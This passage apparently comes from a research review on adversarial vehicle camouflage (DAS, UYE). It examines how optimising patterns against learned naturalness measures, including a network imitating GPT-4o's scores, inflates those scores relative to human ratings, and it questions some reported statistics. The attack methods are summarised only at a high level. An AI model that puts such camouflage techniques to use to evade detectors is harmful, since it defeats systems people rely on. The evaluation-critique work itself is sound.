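Li and colleagues tested this kind of optimisation with DPA. They added its predicted rating to the goals of the DAS attack, with a weight γ of 1, 2 or 3, and showed the resulting cars to 11 people who had not taken part in PAN. These are the results compared with the original DAS:

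| Weight γ | Change in people's ratings | F value | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no significant change | 0.02 | .874 |
| 2 | +18.93% | 12.05 | < .001 |
| 3 | +18.93% | 3.82 | < .05 |

The result for γ = 2 is good evidence that people preferred the new pattern, and the attack did not become less effective. An 18.93% increase is about 0.4 points for a pattern that scores a little over 2, so the car would still look much less natural than PAN's clean cars.

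The result for γ = 3 is doubtful. The researchers report F(1,110) = 3.82, but the 5% threshold for that test is about 3.93, so the p-value should be about .053. The 110 in brackets is also puzzling, because two patterns with 110 ratings each would normally give 218. The threshold would then be 3.88, still slightly above 3.82. Both weights are also unlikely to have improved the ratings by exactly 18.93%. With the same improvement and number of ratings, the ratings for γ = 3 would have to vary far more than those for the other weight to give such a small F value, so one of the percentages may be a copying error.

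DAS also has its own setting that keeps the pattern closer to a familiar picture. Adding DPA improved the ratings by 8.65% compared with the most natural-looking version this setting produced. The setting could therefore have provided about half of the improvement without DPA.

These ratings show that a measure can remain useful as an optimisation target, at least when the optimisation is mild and the measure was trained on images from the same attack. DPA was trained on DAS images, so its predictions for them should be among its best.

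Xie and colleagues optimised against an AI judge in a more indirect way. They could not use GPT-4o itself, because the calculation requires access to a model's internal workings. Instead, they collected 5,000 of its scores and trained a smaller network to imitate them. They then designed camouflage to get high scores from the imitation and used GPT-4o to evaluate the results. These are the scores for camouflage with no requirement to stay close to the background pattern:

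| Weight on predicted naturalness | GPT-4o's score (higher is better) | Predicted gaze on the vehicle (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.78 | 0.395 |
| 0.1 | 6.32 | 0.393 |
| 0.2 | 6.45 | 0.387 |

GPT-4o's score rose by more than 2.5 points, while the score from another model, which predicts where people look, barely changed. The two models measure different things, so this doesn't prove that the improvement was false. But GPT-4o scored the attacked vehicle as more natural than the unpainted one, which got only 5.23. Optimisation is not the only reason, because GPT-4o also scored the plain background pattern (5.60) above the unpainted vehicle. Nobody asked people to rate the unpainted vehicle, which would have been the obvious check.

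The volunteers rated the finished UYE pattern and its closest rival, DAC, and put DAC ahead by 0.12 points, whereas GPT-4o's scores put UYE ahead by 0.75. The volunteers' difference is too small to show that DAC looks better, but their ratings show no sign of the clear lead UYE had with GPT-4o, whose scores had guided its design. For camouflage on a real toy truck, the researchers report only GPT-4o's scores, which again put UYE above the bare truck (6.07 compared with 4.89).

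Research on animal camouflage has the same problem. *SeamCam* (2026) presents a measure of how hard it is to find an animal in a picture. When people judged which of two pictures had the harder animal to find, the measure matched their choice in about 79% of cases, compared with 53% for an older measure and 50% for guessing. An image generator was then trained to score well on this measure. Its pictures scored best on it, as expected, and also on two measures of realism and general appeal. The latter result is more useful evidence because the training had not targeted those two measures.

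Fresh raters provide a stronger check, because nobody has selected the patterns to suit their mistakes. They should see the pattern before and after optimisation, along with a clean object, without knowing which is which. Researchers can then compare the predicted improvement with the one people report. If a measure predicts a gain of 1.5 points and people report 0.3, most of the predicted gain came from errors in the measure. The new ratings can help train a better version, but patterns optimised against that version would again need raters who had no part in its training.
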